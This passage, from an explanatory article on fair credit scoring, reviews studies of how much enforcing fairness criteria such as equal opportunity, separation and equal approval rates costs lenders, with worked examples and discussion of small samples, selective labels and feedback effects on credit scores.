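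Hardt and colleagues' method can move the cutoffs because it can use applicants' scores, whereas the IBM code starts from the lender's existing decisions. The code builds on the method in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017), which randomly flips some approvals to refusals and some refusals to approvals. As *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) explains, the new decision depends only on the old decision and the applicant's group. The code calculates four probabilities, one for each combination of old decision and group, and does not use how close an applicant was to the cutoff.

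For the lender in the example, the code would refuse a random 18% of the older applicants it had approved and approve a random 16% of the younger applicants it had refused:

| | Older, before | Younger, before | Both groups, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 88% | 67% | 72% |
| Defaulters approved | 40% | 20% | 33% |

This satisfies separation exactly, but about 92% of the older applicants who lose their loans would have repaid. A stricter cutoff would have refused the riskiest approved applicants instead. Profit falls 12%, from 15.40 to 13.54 euros. The drop is 32% when it includes the extra charge in the study's profit formula for refusing applicants who would have repaid.

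The code also optimizes the wrong quantity for a lender. Among the rules that equalize error rates, it selects the one with the largest difference between the approval rates of repayers and defaulters. This gives a percentage point the same weight in either rate, regardless of the size of each group. On Home Credit, where about 92% of applicants repay, approving one more percent of repayers is worth about 11 times as much as refusing one more percent of defaulters (0.2664 × 0.92 against 0.275 × 0.08). The selected rule may therefore reject many profitable borrowers to avoid a few defaults.

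This also happens in the small example. Approving all 100 applicants would equalize the error rates and earn 15.81 euros, more than the lender originally made. The code rejects this option because that would approve repayers and defaulters at the same rate.

The processor's loss of profit fits this explanation. Approval rates hardly differed between processors in the appendix, so the equalized odds processor must have lost money mainly by approving the wrong people. It did especially badly on the Taiwan and Give Me Some Credit data sets, where its AUC was between 0.57 and 0.70. For a rule that only says yes or no, AUC is

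AUC = ½ × (1 + approval rate of repayers − approval rate of defaulters)

An AUC of 0.57 therefore means the rule approved repayers only 14 percentage points more often than defaulters. Approving applicants at random would give an AUC of 0.50.

The worse separation is partly a result of averaging, because the processor improved SP on four of the seven data sets and a few large failures must have outweighed those improvements. Its four probabilities also depend on error rates in the validation loans, and those rates may be based on very few people. A fifth of the German training loans is 120 records. About 23 of these belong to young borrowers, and perhaps seven of those 23 loans ended in default.

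### The benchmark that favors post-processing

Cruz and Hardt got much better results from post-processing, which is compatible with this failure because their version uses scores and allows a chosen gap in error rates. In one of their examples, allowing a 5-point gap removed the need for random decisions.

Cruz and Hardt also explain that researchers often test exact equality because it has a simple and efficient algorithm, while popular software packages lacked one for approximate equality. Their main tests used four racial groups, but the result was the same with only the two largest, so it doesn't depend on having more groups than the credit study.

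Even the credit study provides only weak evidence against post-processing. Reject option classification also acts after training, and it improved separation more than the prejudice remover or reweighing did. The poor result for equalized odds is best read as evidence against one piece of software.

Cruz and Hardt's benchmark included no loan data. They left out the German credit data because they considered it too small and too old, and because encoding errors make it impossible to recover each borrower's sex accurately.

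### Two partial replications

Kozodoi and colleagues published their code and results, but anyone rerunning the models has to obtain the raw data separately. The closest follow-ups are two smaller studies.

Moldovan (2022), in *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring*, tested 12 methods on the German data and on 21,568 consumer loans from a Romanian bank, again splitting borrowers at age 25. The gap below is the signed SP, so a negative number means the model approved young people less readily.

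| Method | Romanian profit | Romanian gap | German profit | German gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.321 | −0.395 | 0.157 | −0.195 |
| Reweighing | 0.319 | −0.026 | 0.160 | −0.095 |
| Reject option classification | 0.313 | 0.153 | 0.119 | 0.022 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.289 | −0.054 | 0.076 | 0.071 |
| Prejudice remover | 0.269 | – | 0.074 | −0.196 |

On the Romanian loans, reweighing removed most of the gap for less than 1% of profit, which supports the finding that partial fairness can be cheap. But the methods ranked very differently than in the larger study. Reweighing and reject option classification kept more profit than the other ten methods on both data sets, while the methods that act during training did worse. The prejudice remover, which lost little profit in the larger study, failed to reduce the gap or gave unstable results. Moldovan suggests that the method's design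 may be the cause.

Moldovan's published formula can't have produced the profit of 0.321 reported for the unconstrained model on the Romanian data. The formula multiplies the approval rate of repayers by a return of 0.34, then subtracts the approval rate of defaulters multiplied by a loss of 0.9. For a model that accurate, the result can't exceed 0.19.

The numbers fit a different measure, profit per euro lent. With 5.7% of borrowers defaulting, approving everyone would earn 0.943 × 0.34 − 0.057 × 0.9 = 0.269 per euro, the same figure as for the prejudice remover. On this reading, the unconstrained model earns only 0.052 more per euro than approving everyone. Reweighing loses 4% of that improvement and reject option classification loses 15%. The measure also leaves out the total amount lent, so a strict rule can look good while earning less in total.

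Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *The more the merrier*, applied the same eight processors to the German data and to simulated data, alone and in pairs, and measured accuracy instead of profit. On the German data, their frontier shows a 33% improvement in separation for a loss of less than 2% in accuracy. Pairs that included the equalized odds processor tended to have the worst separation, and pairing it with reweighing gave the worst result of all.

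Pérez-Peralta and colleagues print SP with the same reversed subscripts as the journal article by Kozodoi and colleagues. The reversed formula can make an unfair lender look almost fair. If they used it in their calculations, their separation results, including the 33%, are unreliable and can't be counted as confirmation.

The accuracy figures show that a good fairness score can mean little by itself. The prejudice remover combined with group-wise Platt scaling had a near-perfect separation score of 0.03 but was right only 37% of the time. The most accurate pair reached 70%, about what a lender would get by approving everyone, since 30% of the borrowers in the data defaulted.

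### One age split and one set of prices

Kozodoi and colleagues measured fairness only between people on either side of age 25, so their results don't show what it would cost to narrow gaps by race or sex. Group size alone could change that cost a lot. In the earlier two-group example, equal approval rates cost the lender far less when the disadvantaged group was only a tenth of applicants. Young people make up close to that share in these data sets, while the numbers of women and men are usually more even.

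The choice of 25 is partly a convention. Moldovan found that the Romanian data pointed to a split at 23, but kept 25 so that the results would be comparable with earlier research.

The study also applied the same return of 0.2664 and the same distribution of losses to every loan in all seven data sets, which puts the break-even probability of repayment at 0.51. Moldovan set a return of 0.34 and a loss of 0.9 after discussions with the Romanian bank, which implies a break-even probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.34) = 0.73. Lending to applicants with a 60% chance of repaying would therefore be profitable on average under the larger study's values but would lose money under Moldovan's.

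## Profit and fairness measured on other lending data

Studies of other lending data estimate that full equality between groups costs a lender from less than 1% to about 30% of its profit. The range comes from differences in the fairness criterion, the applicants, the initial gap between groups and the decision rules the lender can use.

### Race and US credit scores

Hardt and colleagues tested their group-specific cutoffs on the Federal Reserve's credit score data from 2003. They compared Asian, Black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white people, and defined a defaulter as anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 to 24 months.

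Their hypothetical lender breaks even on a loan with an 82% chance of repayment, so one default cancels the gains from about 4.6 repaid loans (82 / 18). In these data, 82% of borrowers with a score of 620, a common minimum for prime loans, repay. They compared each rule with the most profitable one, which sets a separate cutoff for each group at the score where 82% of that group's borrowers repay.

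| Rule | Share of maximum profit kept | Cost relative to a shared cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cutoff | 99.3% | – |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% | 6.5% |
| Separation | 80.2% | 19% |
| Independence | 69.8% | 30% |

The last column uses the shared cutoff as its baseline because US lenders generally can't take race into account. Using race would add only 0.7% to the lender's profit.

Among applicants who would repay, Black applicants were much less likely than white or Asian applicants to qualify under the shared cutoff. Independence reversed this gap, because the lender has to approve a larger share of the repayers in a group with fewer of them. Equal opportunity closes the gap without reversing it, and costs the lender less than a quarter as much as independence.

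Separation costs about three times as much as equal opportunity because the score predicts repayment better for white people than for the other groups. As in the earlier two-group example, the lender has to judge every group only as accurately as the one it predicts worst, which can reduce profit even if that group is tiny. People who would repay then find it slightly harder to get a loan in all four groups.

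These costs are for complete equality. Tossing a coin for each applicant to choose between the shared cutoff and the independence rule would halve the gaps in approval rates and cost the lender about 15%. Adjusting the cutoffs directly should cost less. If costs rose with the square of the reduction, as in the earlier two-group example, halving the gaps would cost about 7%.

The low cost of equal opportunity depends on a broad definition of default, which counts anyone who defaulted on at least one account. At a score of 620, 18% of people met this definition, but only about 2% would default on a particular new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose the broad definition because it shows the differences between criteria more clearly.

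Suppose instead that the risk on a new loan is one ninth of the broad risk at every score, and that the lender still breaks even at 620. If a repaid loan earns r, an applicant with default probability d brings an expected profit of

r × (1 − d / d*)

where d* is the default probability at break-even. Dividing both d and d* by nine leaves their ratio unchanged, so independence would still cost about 30%. But almost everyone in every group would now repay, so equal approval rates among repayers would be nearly the same as equal approval rates overall. Equal opportunity would probably also cost close to 30%.

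### Women and men in the German data

The fairness criterion also made a large difference when Gupta and colleagues studied women and men in the German credit data. Group-specific rules could keep about 98% of maximum profit when judged by the welfare of the worse-off group (the Rawlsian measure), but less than 75% when they closed the welfare gap between the groups (the egalitarian measure).

One likely reason is that lenders' and borrowers' interests often align, since both gain from a repaid loan and lose from a default. A profitable rule can therefore already be close to the best rule for the worse-off group. Closing the egalitarian gap may instead mean refusing profitable applicants in the better-off group.

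Shared rules did much worse on the egalitarian measure. Unlike group-specific rules, they could not bring the gap close to zero without a substantial loss of profit.

The data set has only 1,000 loans, and some of the results changed a lot on new data. With group-specific fixed cutoffs, the egalitarian frontier covered 0.82 of the area between the worst and ideal outcomes on the training loans but only 0.63 on the test loans. For shared rules, randomizing decisions raised the share from 0.18 to 0.35 on the training loans but only from 0.29 to 0.31 on the test loans.

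The loans are also decades old, and the records of borrowers' sex are unreliable. The contrast between 98% and 75% illustrates well how much the criterion matters, but it is weak evidence of what fairness would cost a lender today.

### Lower-income neighborhoods

A much larger study found that equal opportunity can cost a lender very little. In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues at the Philadelphia Fed (2022) used US credit bureau records from 2000 to 2021 to compare people in low- and moderate-income neighborhoods with everyone else. A neighborhood counts as low- or moderate-income if its median income is less than 80% of the median for the surrounding metropolitan area, or for the state if it lies outside a metropolitan area.

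They trained a logistic regression and a gradient boosting model on two years of records, tested them on two later years, and repeated this for eight periods. Like Hardt and colleagues, they defined default as falling at least 90 days behind on any account, but they specifically looked for defaults within two years. They left out people already that far behind.

Their profit measure, repaid loans minus four times defaults, uses the four-to-one ratio mentioned earlier. It is not in dollars, and the right multiple depends on the product. A lender might need six good accounts to cover the loss from one bad account on prime credit cards, but only about three in subprime lending.

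In the most recent period, the boosting model with a shared cutoff approved 85% of creditworthy people in lower-income neighborhoods and 91% of those elsewhere. Lowering the cutoff for the lower-income neighborhoods closed the gap. Across all the test periods, this cost about 0.6% of profit.

Meursault and colleagues left the cutoff for other areas unchanged so that nobody there would lose access to credit. Raising that cutoff slightly while lowering the first one, as in Hardt and colleagues' method, would have cost the lender slightly less.

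The change also raised the share of people in lower-income neighborhoods who would get a loan and default, from 2.3% to 4.1%. According to the paper, the share who would get a loan and repay it rose from 58.6% to 68.2%, but this seems to be a misprint. Closing a gap of 6 or 7 points among repayers can't add 9.6 points to their share of the population. An increase that large would also have raised profit, by 9.6 − 4 × 1.8 = 2.4 units per 100 residents, but the study found a loss. An increase to about 63% would fit both results. The lender would then gain about 2.5 repayers for each extra defaulter, well short of the four it needs to break even.

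A better model can more than make up for this loss. With maximum profit set at 1,000, the logistic regression with a shared cutoff earned just under 990 and had a 7-point gap, while the boosting model with separate cutoffs earned just under 995 and had no gap. *One threshold doesn't fit all* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the paper, concludes that the gains from machine learning outweigh the cost to lenders. This holds for a lender that adopts the better model and separate cutoffs together. But a lender that would have adopted the better model anyway could have earned the full 1,000, so fairness still costs it 0.6% of its profit.

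### Finding the features behind a gap

A lender that can't use separate cutoffs can try to find out which features cause the gap. Hurlin and colleagues first test whether the difference between groups is larger than chance would explain. They then give every applicant the same value for one feature, such as income, run the model again and repeat the test. If some value makes the difference statistically insignificant, the feature is a candidate for removal. The lender can keep the feature fixed at that value without retraining the model.

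When gender can be inferred only from a combination of features, such as income, sector and employment history, fixing one of them can be enough to prevent the inference. In the database of retail borrowers, some candidate features were strongly correlated with gender or default, and others only weakly. A search for obvious proxies would probably have missed the weakly correlated ones.

Hurlin and colleagues found that holding a single feature constant could make a model pass their fairness tests while preserving its overall predictive performance. This method offered a better trade-off between fairness and performance than alternatives that re-estimate the model. Several features and values can work, so they used a Pareto frontier to choose among them. They also found that a model's fairness depended heavily on the settings of its learning algorithm, which suggests that a lender should compare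 several settings before removing any features.

However, passing the test shows partial fairness at best, because a model can pass with a sizable gap in approval rates when there are few applicants. Suppose a lender approves 70% of 60 older applicants and 60% of 40 younger ones. The standard chi-squared test gives a value of 1.07, below the usual limit of 3.84, so the lender passes. With ten times as many applicants and the same approval rates, the value is 10.7 and the lender fails.

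*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) also reports fairer approval rates with little loss of predictive accuracy and without separate cutoffs, although its figures have serious problems. The study used 20,000 applications to an online lender in Southern Europe, with a default rate of 15.2%, and identified a disadvantaged group from ZIP codes and surnames. Reweighing the training data for a logistic regression raised the ratio of this group's approval rate to everyone else's from 0.67 to 0.85, while AUC fell from 0.734 to 0.723. Adversarial debiasing of a boosting model raised the ratio from 0.61 to 0.84, while AUC fell from 0.783 to 0.765.

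The starting ratio of 0.67 comes from approval rates of 11.4% and 17.1%. Yet the same model supposedly approved 52.8% and 69.3% of the people in each group who would repay. Since about 85% of all applicants repay, the overall approval rate would have to be at least 55%. The logistic regression's probabilities are also less accurate than assigning everyone a 15.2% chance of default, with an average squared error of 0.162 rather than 0.129. The study doesn't measure profit either, so it provides little evidence of what fairness costs a lender.

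### Microloans approved at random

Most of these profit figures are calculated from assumed gains and losses. *Profits and Social Impacts* (Athey, Fava and colleagues, 2026) instead uses repayment data from experiments in South Africa, the Philippines and Bosnia, in which lenders approved some microcredit applicants at random. For these applicants, random approval avoids the selective labels problem described earlier. They were all close to the lenders' usual cutoffs, so the results may not hold for much safer or riskier people.

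Athey and colleagues used machine learning to predict the profit on each loan. They estimated that better targeting could have raised the average profit margin of two of the three lenders by 7 to 9 percentage points, but would have excluded more women and lower-income households.

They then tested a rule that holds the income distribution of borrowers roughly constant. According to Altiorem's *Profits and social impacts*, a summary of the study, the first rule lends to the most profitable third of all applicants, and the second lends to the most profitable third within each fifth of the income distribution. The second rule therefore satisfies independence by income, since every income band has the same approval rate. The gains in profit margin were as follows:

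| | Most profitable third overall | Most profitable third in each income band | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 7.4 points | 3.6 points | 51% |
| Philippines | 8.6 points | 5.5 points | 36% |
| All three countries | 4.8 points | 2.5 points | 48% |

In Bosnia, the models couldn't reliably predict which applicants would be most profitable.

The balanced rule loses half of the gain from targeting, but a much smaller share of total profit. If the South African lender had started with a margin of 20%, unrestricted targeting would have raised it to 27.4% and the balanced rule to 23.6%. The balanced rule would then cost 3.8 / 27.4, or 14% of the profit from unrestricted targeting. With a starting margin of 40%, it would cost 8%. In both cases the lender would still earn more than it did before targeting. In the Philadelphia Fed study, the gain from the better model likewise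 exceeded the cost of separate cutoffs.

The balanced rule equalizes approval rates by income only, so a gap between women and men could remain. The study also can't show whether the most profitable loans are the most useful to borrowers. Altiorem gives estimated income gains of 18% in South Africa and 47% in the Philippines under profit-maximizing lending, but the standard errors are 31% and 37%, so the true effects could be large, zero or negative.

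Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, also used a financial measure of return, but studied a different kind of gap. They measured how much each rejected mortgage applicant would have to change, for instance by reducing their debt, to be approved. Rejected women needed to change more than rejected men, even when the model satisfied standard fairness criteria.

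Adding a penalty for this difference during training cut it by more than half with modest changes in predictive performance. A version of the penalty that accounted for how changing one feature affects others cut the difference by more than 90%, but with larger losses in predictive performance and return. The lender's risk-adjusted return on capital fell but stayed positive, which is only mildly reassuring because a portfolio with a positive return can still earn less than the lender's cost of capital.

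### Why the costs differ

The table compares the main results. Hardt and colleagues measure costs relative to a shared cutoff, while Gupta and colleagues measure them relative to maximum profit.

| Study | Groups | Change in the gap | Profit measure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardt and colleagues | Four racial groups, US | Equal opportunity gap closed | Repaid loans minus 4.6 × defaults | 6.5% |
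| | | Separation gaps closed | Same | 19% |
| | | Independence gap closed | Same | 30% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Women and men, Germany | Rawlsian score improved | Interest minus default losses | About 2% |
| | | Egalitarian gap closed | Same | More than 25% |
| Meursault and colleagues | Lower-income and other neighborhoods, US | Equal opportunity gap cut from about 6 points to 0 | Repaid loans minus 4 × defaults | 0.6% |
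| Athey and colleagues | Income bands, South Africa | Independence gap closed | Profit margin on real loans | 3.8 points of margin |
| | Income bands, Philippines | Independence gap closed | Same | 3.1 points of margin |
| Hurlin and colleagues | Women and men | Gap no longer statistically significant | Predictive performance | Little loss |
| Fang and colleagues | Women and men | Effort gap cut by more than half | Risk-adjusted return on capital | Lower return, still positive |

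The differences among Hardt and colleagues' results come from the criterion, because all three rows use the same people, score and assumed prices. The difference between Gupta and colleagues' two results also comes from the criterion.

The populations studied probably explain most of the difference between the 6.5% and 0.6% costs of equal opportunity. Both studies define default in nearly the same way and have similar break-even probabilities (82% and 80%), but one compares racial groups and the other compares neighborhoods, whose residents are more mixed. If costs rise with the square of the gap between groups, a gap about three times as wide would be enough to explain a tenfold difference in cost. Meursault and colleagues also excluded people already in default and used a newer model, either of which could have lowered the cost further.

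The South African and Philippine data come from different populations and lenders, but the fairness criterion was the same, equal approval rates by income. Meeting it removed half of the gain from targeting in one country and about a third in the other. The cost should be higher where income predicts profit better, because the most profitable applicants are then more concentrated in a few income bands.

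The cost also depends on which lending rules are available. Kozodoi and colleagues found an average cost of more than 35%, which is higher than any percentage in the table. This is probably partly because none of their methods could lower the cutoff for young applicants alone, the way Meursault and colleagues did for lower-income neighborhoods.

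## What a frontier drawn from past loans can miss

Most of these cost estimates come from samples of past loans. A sample may include very few people from the smaller group, and it usually lacks outcomes for the applicants a lender refused. It also describes borrowers as they were before the lender changed its rule.

### Small groups

Kozodoi and colleagues had only 400 German test loans, about 76 of them to people under 25. If those young borrowers defaulted at the overall rate of 30%, their false positive rate is based on only about 23 defaults.

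The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth that results from chance alone. For a rate p measured on n people, it is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a lender measures a false positive rate of 50% in a sample of 23, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 40% or 60%.

The table repeats the calculation for all seven data sets and adds the standard error of SP, the study's single measure of separation. It assumes error rates of 0.5 and the same default rate in both age groups.

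| Data set | Test loans | Borrowers under 25 | Of whom defaulted | Standard error of their false positive rate | Standard error of SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 400 | 76 | 23 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Benelux | 1,249 | 150 | 49 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Taiwan | 9,412 | 1,318 | 303 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| UK | 12,000 | 2,400 | 96 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| PAKDD | 20,000 | 2,200 | 572 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 60,000 | 1,200 | 84 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
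| Home Credit | 123,004 | 4,920 | 394 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The size of a data set is a poor guide to how precise the estimates from it will be. Give Me Some Credit has over six times as many loans as the Taiwan data but less than a third as many young defaulters, because few of its borrowers are young and few default.

Near-perfect fairness is especially hard to verify on small samples. A model with a measured SP of zero on the German data could easily have a true value of 0.10. A perfectly fair model would have an average measured SP of about 0.055 on these loans, because SP ignores the direction of a gap and chance can only push it up from zero. A lender with the same mix of borrowers would need around 19,000 test loans to measure SP to within about 0.02.

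The profit estimates are uncertain too. On the German data, their standard error is about 0.012 per euro lent, slightly more than the 0.01 that Kozodoi and colleagues give as the maximum cost of getting SP below 0.2. The difference in profit between two models can usually be estimated more precisely than either model's profit, because both are evaluated on the same borrowers and make the same decision about most of them. A lender should therefore calculate a standard error for the difference.

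### Lucky models

Choosing the best of many models by their results on the test loans favors models that did well partly by chance. The 2022 study produced 135 models per data set. If they were all equally profitable and their measurement errors were independent, the best would appear about 2.6 standard errors more profitable than it was, which is 0.03 per euro on the German data. The errors are correlated because all the models are tested on the same loans, but even with a correlation of 0.9, the best model would look about 0.01 per euro too profitable.

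Luck can even create a trade-off where none exists. Suppose a lender tests 100 rules that all have a true profit of 5.00 and a true gap of 10 points. The standard errors are 0.10 for profit and 2 points for the gap, and all the errors are independent. In order of measured profit, the second rule has a 1 in 2 chance of having the smallest gap so far and staying on the frontier, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. The expected number of rules on the frontier is therefore

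1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 = 5.2

These rules appear to offer a choice between profit and fairness:

| | Average measured profit | Average measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rule with the highest measured profit | 5.25 | 10 |
| Rule with the smallest measured gap | 5.00 | 5 |
| True values for all 100 rules | 5.00 | 10 |

The lender would conclude that halving the gap costs about 5% of profit, although the rules are identical. On a new sample of loans, both chosen rules would again average a profit of 5.00 and a gap of 10.

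This is why a lender should report results from a fresh sample, with a margin of error for each. Five rules and two measures give ten results, and to be 95% confident that all ten margins contain the true values, the lender needs margins of about 2.8 standard errors instead of the usual 2. None of this means that luck explains the 5% average in the 2022 study, where the models really differed and some of the test sets were large.

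Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, developed a way to put statistical limits on a whole frontier. They measure fairness by the difference between two groups' average prediction errors. For each way of weighting the two errors, they estimate the lowest weighted total any rule could achieve, and these estimates trace out the frontier. A lender can then test whether an existing rule lies on the frontier, or whether to drop a particular feature. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, test whether a lender could make a rule fairer without giving up accuracy or profit, a question that also matters in legal disputes.

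### Training on limited data

Testing a model on a fresh sample corrects the estimate of its performance but doesn't improve a model trained on too little data. According to *Statistical Guarantees for Fairness Aware Plug-In Algorithms* (2021), the provable loss of accuracy from adding a fairness requirement is larger with a finite training sample than with unlimited data.

Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study how this loss falls on different groups. They assume that a lender must use one linear model for two groups and chooses how much weight to give each group's prediction error. With unlimited data, each choice of weights would lead to a particular point on the frontier. With limited data, the lender's weighted error is higher, and the balance between the groups may also be different.

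For example, suppose the lender gives both groups equal weight, and limited data raises one group's error by 0.05 and lowers the other's by 0.03. The weighted error would rise by only 0.01, despite the much larger shift between the groups. In any one sample, limited data can lower the error of at most one group.

Error doesn't always rise more for the group with the smaller sample. In one simulation, Fallah and colleagues drew 50 people from one group and 30 from the other, with equally varied features. Error rose by about the same amount for both groups, since they shared one model. In another simulation, each group had 30 people, but one group's features were 2.5 times as spread out, and its error rose more.

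These results also affect how much repayment data a lender should collect from each group. A lender that knows how applicants' features are distributed in each group should collect more outcomes from the group with the greater weight, noisier outcomes or more varied features. If the groups have equal weights and equally noisy outcomes, but one group's features are 2.5 times as spread out, the lender should collect 2.5 times as many outcomes from that group. If the lender doesn't know these distributions and the features predict repayment very differently in the two groups, it should collect similar numbers of outcomes from each.

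Fallah and colleagues also proved a limit on the error that holds along the whole frontier at once, so a lender can look at all the fitted models before choosing one. The limit depends mainly on

1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. With 10,000 older and 100 younger borrowers, this is 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11. Doubling the number of older borrowers reduces it only to 0.107, while adding 100 younger ones reduces it to 0.081. The formula shows which data would help most, but a lender can't turn it directly into a margin of error, because the full limit also depends on unknown features of the population.

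### Unseen repayment

Records of past loans, however many, don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid. A lender that has kept all its old applications can still measure the gap in approval rates under a new rule, but the rule's profit is harder to calculate. In the earlier example, the lender approved 70 of 100 applicants and made 15.40 euros. Suppose a fairer rule also approves 10 of the 30 applicants the lender refused. If all 10 would repay, the lender gains 2.66 euros, and if all 10 would default, it loses 2.75. Without further assumptions, the fairer rule could raise profit by up to 17% or lower it by up to 18%. A stricter rule doesn't create this uncertainty, because the lender knows whether everyone it approved repaid.

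The fairness axis is also uncertain when it measures equal opportunity or separation. The lender approved 44 older and 20 younger people who repaid, and refused 12 older and 18 younger applicants. It therefore approved between 79% and 100% of the older applicants who would repay and between 53% and 100% of the younger ones, depending on how many of those it refused would have repaid. The gap could be anywhere from 47 points in favor of older applicants to 21 points in favor of younger ones.

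Many public data sets contain only people who received credit, which can distort even the gap in approval rates. Suppose the lender tests a stricter rule on its 48 older and 22 younger borrowers, and the rule approves 40 and 20 of them. The approval rates appear to be 83% for older people and 91% for younger people. But 60 older and 40 younger people originally applied, so the real rates are 67% and 50%, which favor older people. The same problem affects the earlier calculation that approving everyone in the Home Credit data would earn about six times the reported profit. If the people in that data had already passed a lender's checks, approving every new applicant could be far less profitable.

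Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, found that a lender can sometimes show that a rule is off the frontier without knowing the missing outcomes. They measure performance by each group's share of wrong decisions and fairness by the gap in approval rates. To test a rule, they fill in the missing outcomes in the rule's favor, assuming that applicants whose outcomes are missing would repay if the rule would approve them and default if it would refuse them.

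If another rule dominates the tested rule even under these favorable assumptions, the tested rule can't be on the frontier. Liu and colleagues then construct a single alternative that makes fewer errors in both groups without widening the approval gap. Both results hold whatever the true outcomes are. If no rule dominates the tested rule under these assumptions, the data can't show whether it is on the frontier.

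The method needs data on approved borrowers of every type, including some who repaid and some who defaulted. A lender that has always refused everyone below a fixed cutoff has no repayment records for them. The result also concerns accuracy rather than profit, so the alternative could still be less profitable.

With stronger assumptions, the lender can estimate the frontier itself. If approval depended only on recorded features and luck, the lender can weight each past loan by 1 divided by that applicant's chance of approval. For example, if the lender approved a quarter of applicants with certain features, each borrower with those features would count as four people. The method fails if loan officers relied on information they didn't record, such as their impression of an applicant in an interview.

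Lenders also use reject inference, which means guessing how refused applicants would have repaid and adding those guesses to the training data. Kozodoi, Lessmann and Alamgir (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, found that this can improve scorecards only modestly, and that correcting how lenders evaluate scorecards was much more promising.

The most reliable solution is to approve some applicants at random, as the microcredit lenders in the earlier experiments did. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) calls this very costly, because the lender has to accept people it would normally refuse. A small sample may still be affordable. Approving a random tenth of the 30 refused applicants would cost the example lender about 4% of its profit, given the return of 0.34 and loss of 0.9 that Moldovan used for Romanian loans. The lender would then have to wait for enough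 of these loans to mature.

### Biased records and noisier scores

The outcomes a lender does see may be wrong or may measure the wrong thing. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2020), Dutta and colleagues argued that fairness and accuracy can appear to conflict because the labels are biased against a disadvantaged group.

Suppose some applicants in each of two groups have a 55% chance of repaying. With the 2022 study's return of 0.2664 and average loss of 0.275, lending to them earns 2.3 cents per euro. If the records wrongly list a tenth of the repayers in one group as defaulters, the recorded repayment rate for these applicants in that group is 49.5%, and lending to them appears to lose 0.7 cents per euro. A frontier based on these records would show approving them as reducing the lender's profit, although it would increase it.

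This problem is probably smaller when the label is the lender's own loss, since an unpaid loan costs the lender money whatever the reason. It is more serious when the label is a stand-in, such as the broad definition of default in the Federal Reserve data.

Scores can also be less informative for one group. Fallah and colleagues cite Blattner and Nelson's *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021) for evidence that credit scores predict default less precisely for historically underserved groups. To see how this could create a trade-off, imagine two groups of 100 people who each want to borrow one euro. In both groups, half have a 90% chance of repaying and half have a 30% chance. The lender can tell the safer borrowers from the riskier ones in group A, but in group B it knows only that the average chance is 60%. It earns 0.10 euros on a repaid loan and loses 0.275 euros on a default, so it breaks even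 when the chance of repayment is about 73%.

| | Approved in A | Approved in B | Profit in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable rule | 50 | 0 | 3.13 |
| Equal approval rates, same data | 50 | 50 at random | 0.63 |
| Most profitable rule with better data on B | 50 | 50 | 6.25 |

With the existing data, equalizing approval rates costs the lender 80% of its profit. With better data on group B, the lender would both double its profit and close the gap. Fairness researchers often treat the available features as fixed, so they leave out this option. But better data can be expensive, and it may not exist for people with little credit history.

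Bias and noise cannot explain every trade-off. Menon and Williamson (2018), among others, trace the conflict to real differences in how likely the groups are to repay. In the earlier two-group example, the lender knew everyone's exact chance of repaying, yet equal approval rates still cost 15.6% of profit. Better data would therefore reduce only the part of the cost caused by errors.

### Effects on borrowers' later scores

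Loans can also change borrowers' credit scores. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, a 2018 paper by Lydia Liu and colleagues, modeled this effect. In its model, a borrower who repays gains points, and one who defaults loses twice as many. Lending more to a disadvantaged group to make lending fairer can therefore lower the group's average score.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting takes away 150. A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying gains 0.8 × 75 − 0.2 × 150 = 30 points on average, while one with a 60% chance loses 15. A loan raises a borrower's expected score only if their chance of repaying is above 150 / (150 + 75), or about 67%. As a lender lowers its cutoff for a group, the first extra loans may raise the group's average score, but later ones may lower it.

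Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, use a similar model to ask whether a fairer rule could eventually be better for the lender too. A lender picks a rule from the frontier for its current applicants, its decisions change their scores, and the same people apply again. Valdrighi and colleagues compare how profitable and fair each rule is on its second use.

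Lending to applicants at the break-even probability can be profitable once later loans are counted. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 1 and a default costs it 5, so it breaks even when the chance of repayment is 5/6, or about 83%. A first loan at this probability earns nothing on average. But if repaying raises a borrower's chance of repaying again to 90%, the next loan to that person earns an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. Borrowers who defaulted now score too low for approval and cost the lender nothing more. Since five in six borrowers repay the first loan, approving an applicant at break-even brings an expected future profit of 5/6 × 0.4 = 0.33, compared with nothing from refusing.

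Valdrighi and colleagues proved that a lender in this position should give fairness at least some weight. Their fairness measure is Rawlsian, meaning that the lender tries to lower the refusal rate of the worse-off group. If approving that group's break-even applicants leaves them more valuable to the lender than refusing them, then a fairer rule dominates every rule that gives fairness too little weight. On its second use, the fairer rule does at least as well on both profit and fairness, and better on one of them.

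An egalitarian measure requires more, because the lender may also close the gap by refusing people in the better-off group. The gain from the worse-off group must exceed the loss from the better-off group, and the group that started worse off must not overtake the other.

### Simulations with US credit scores

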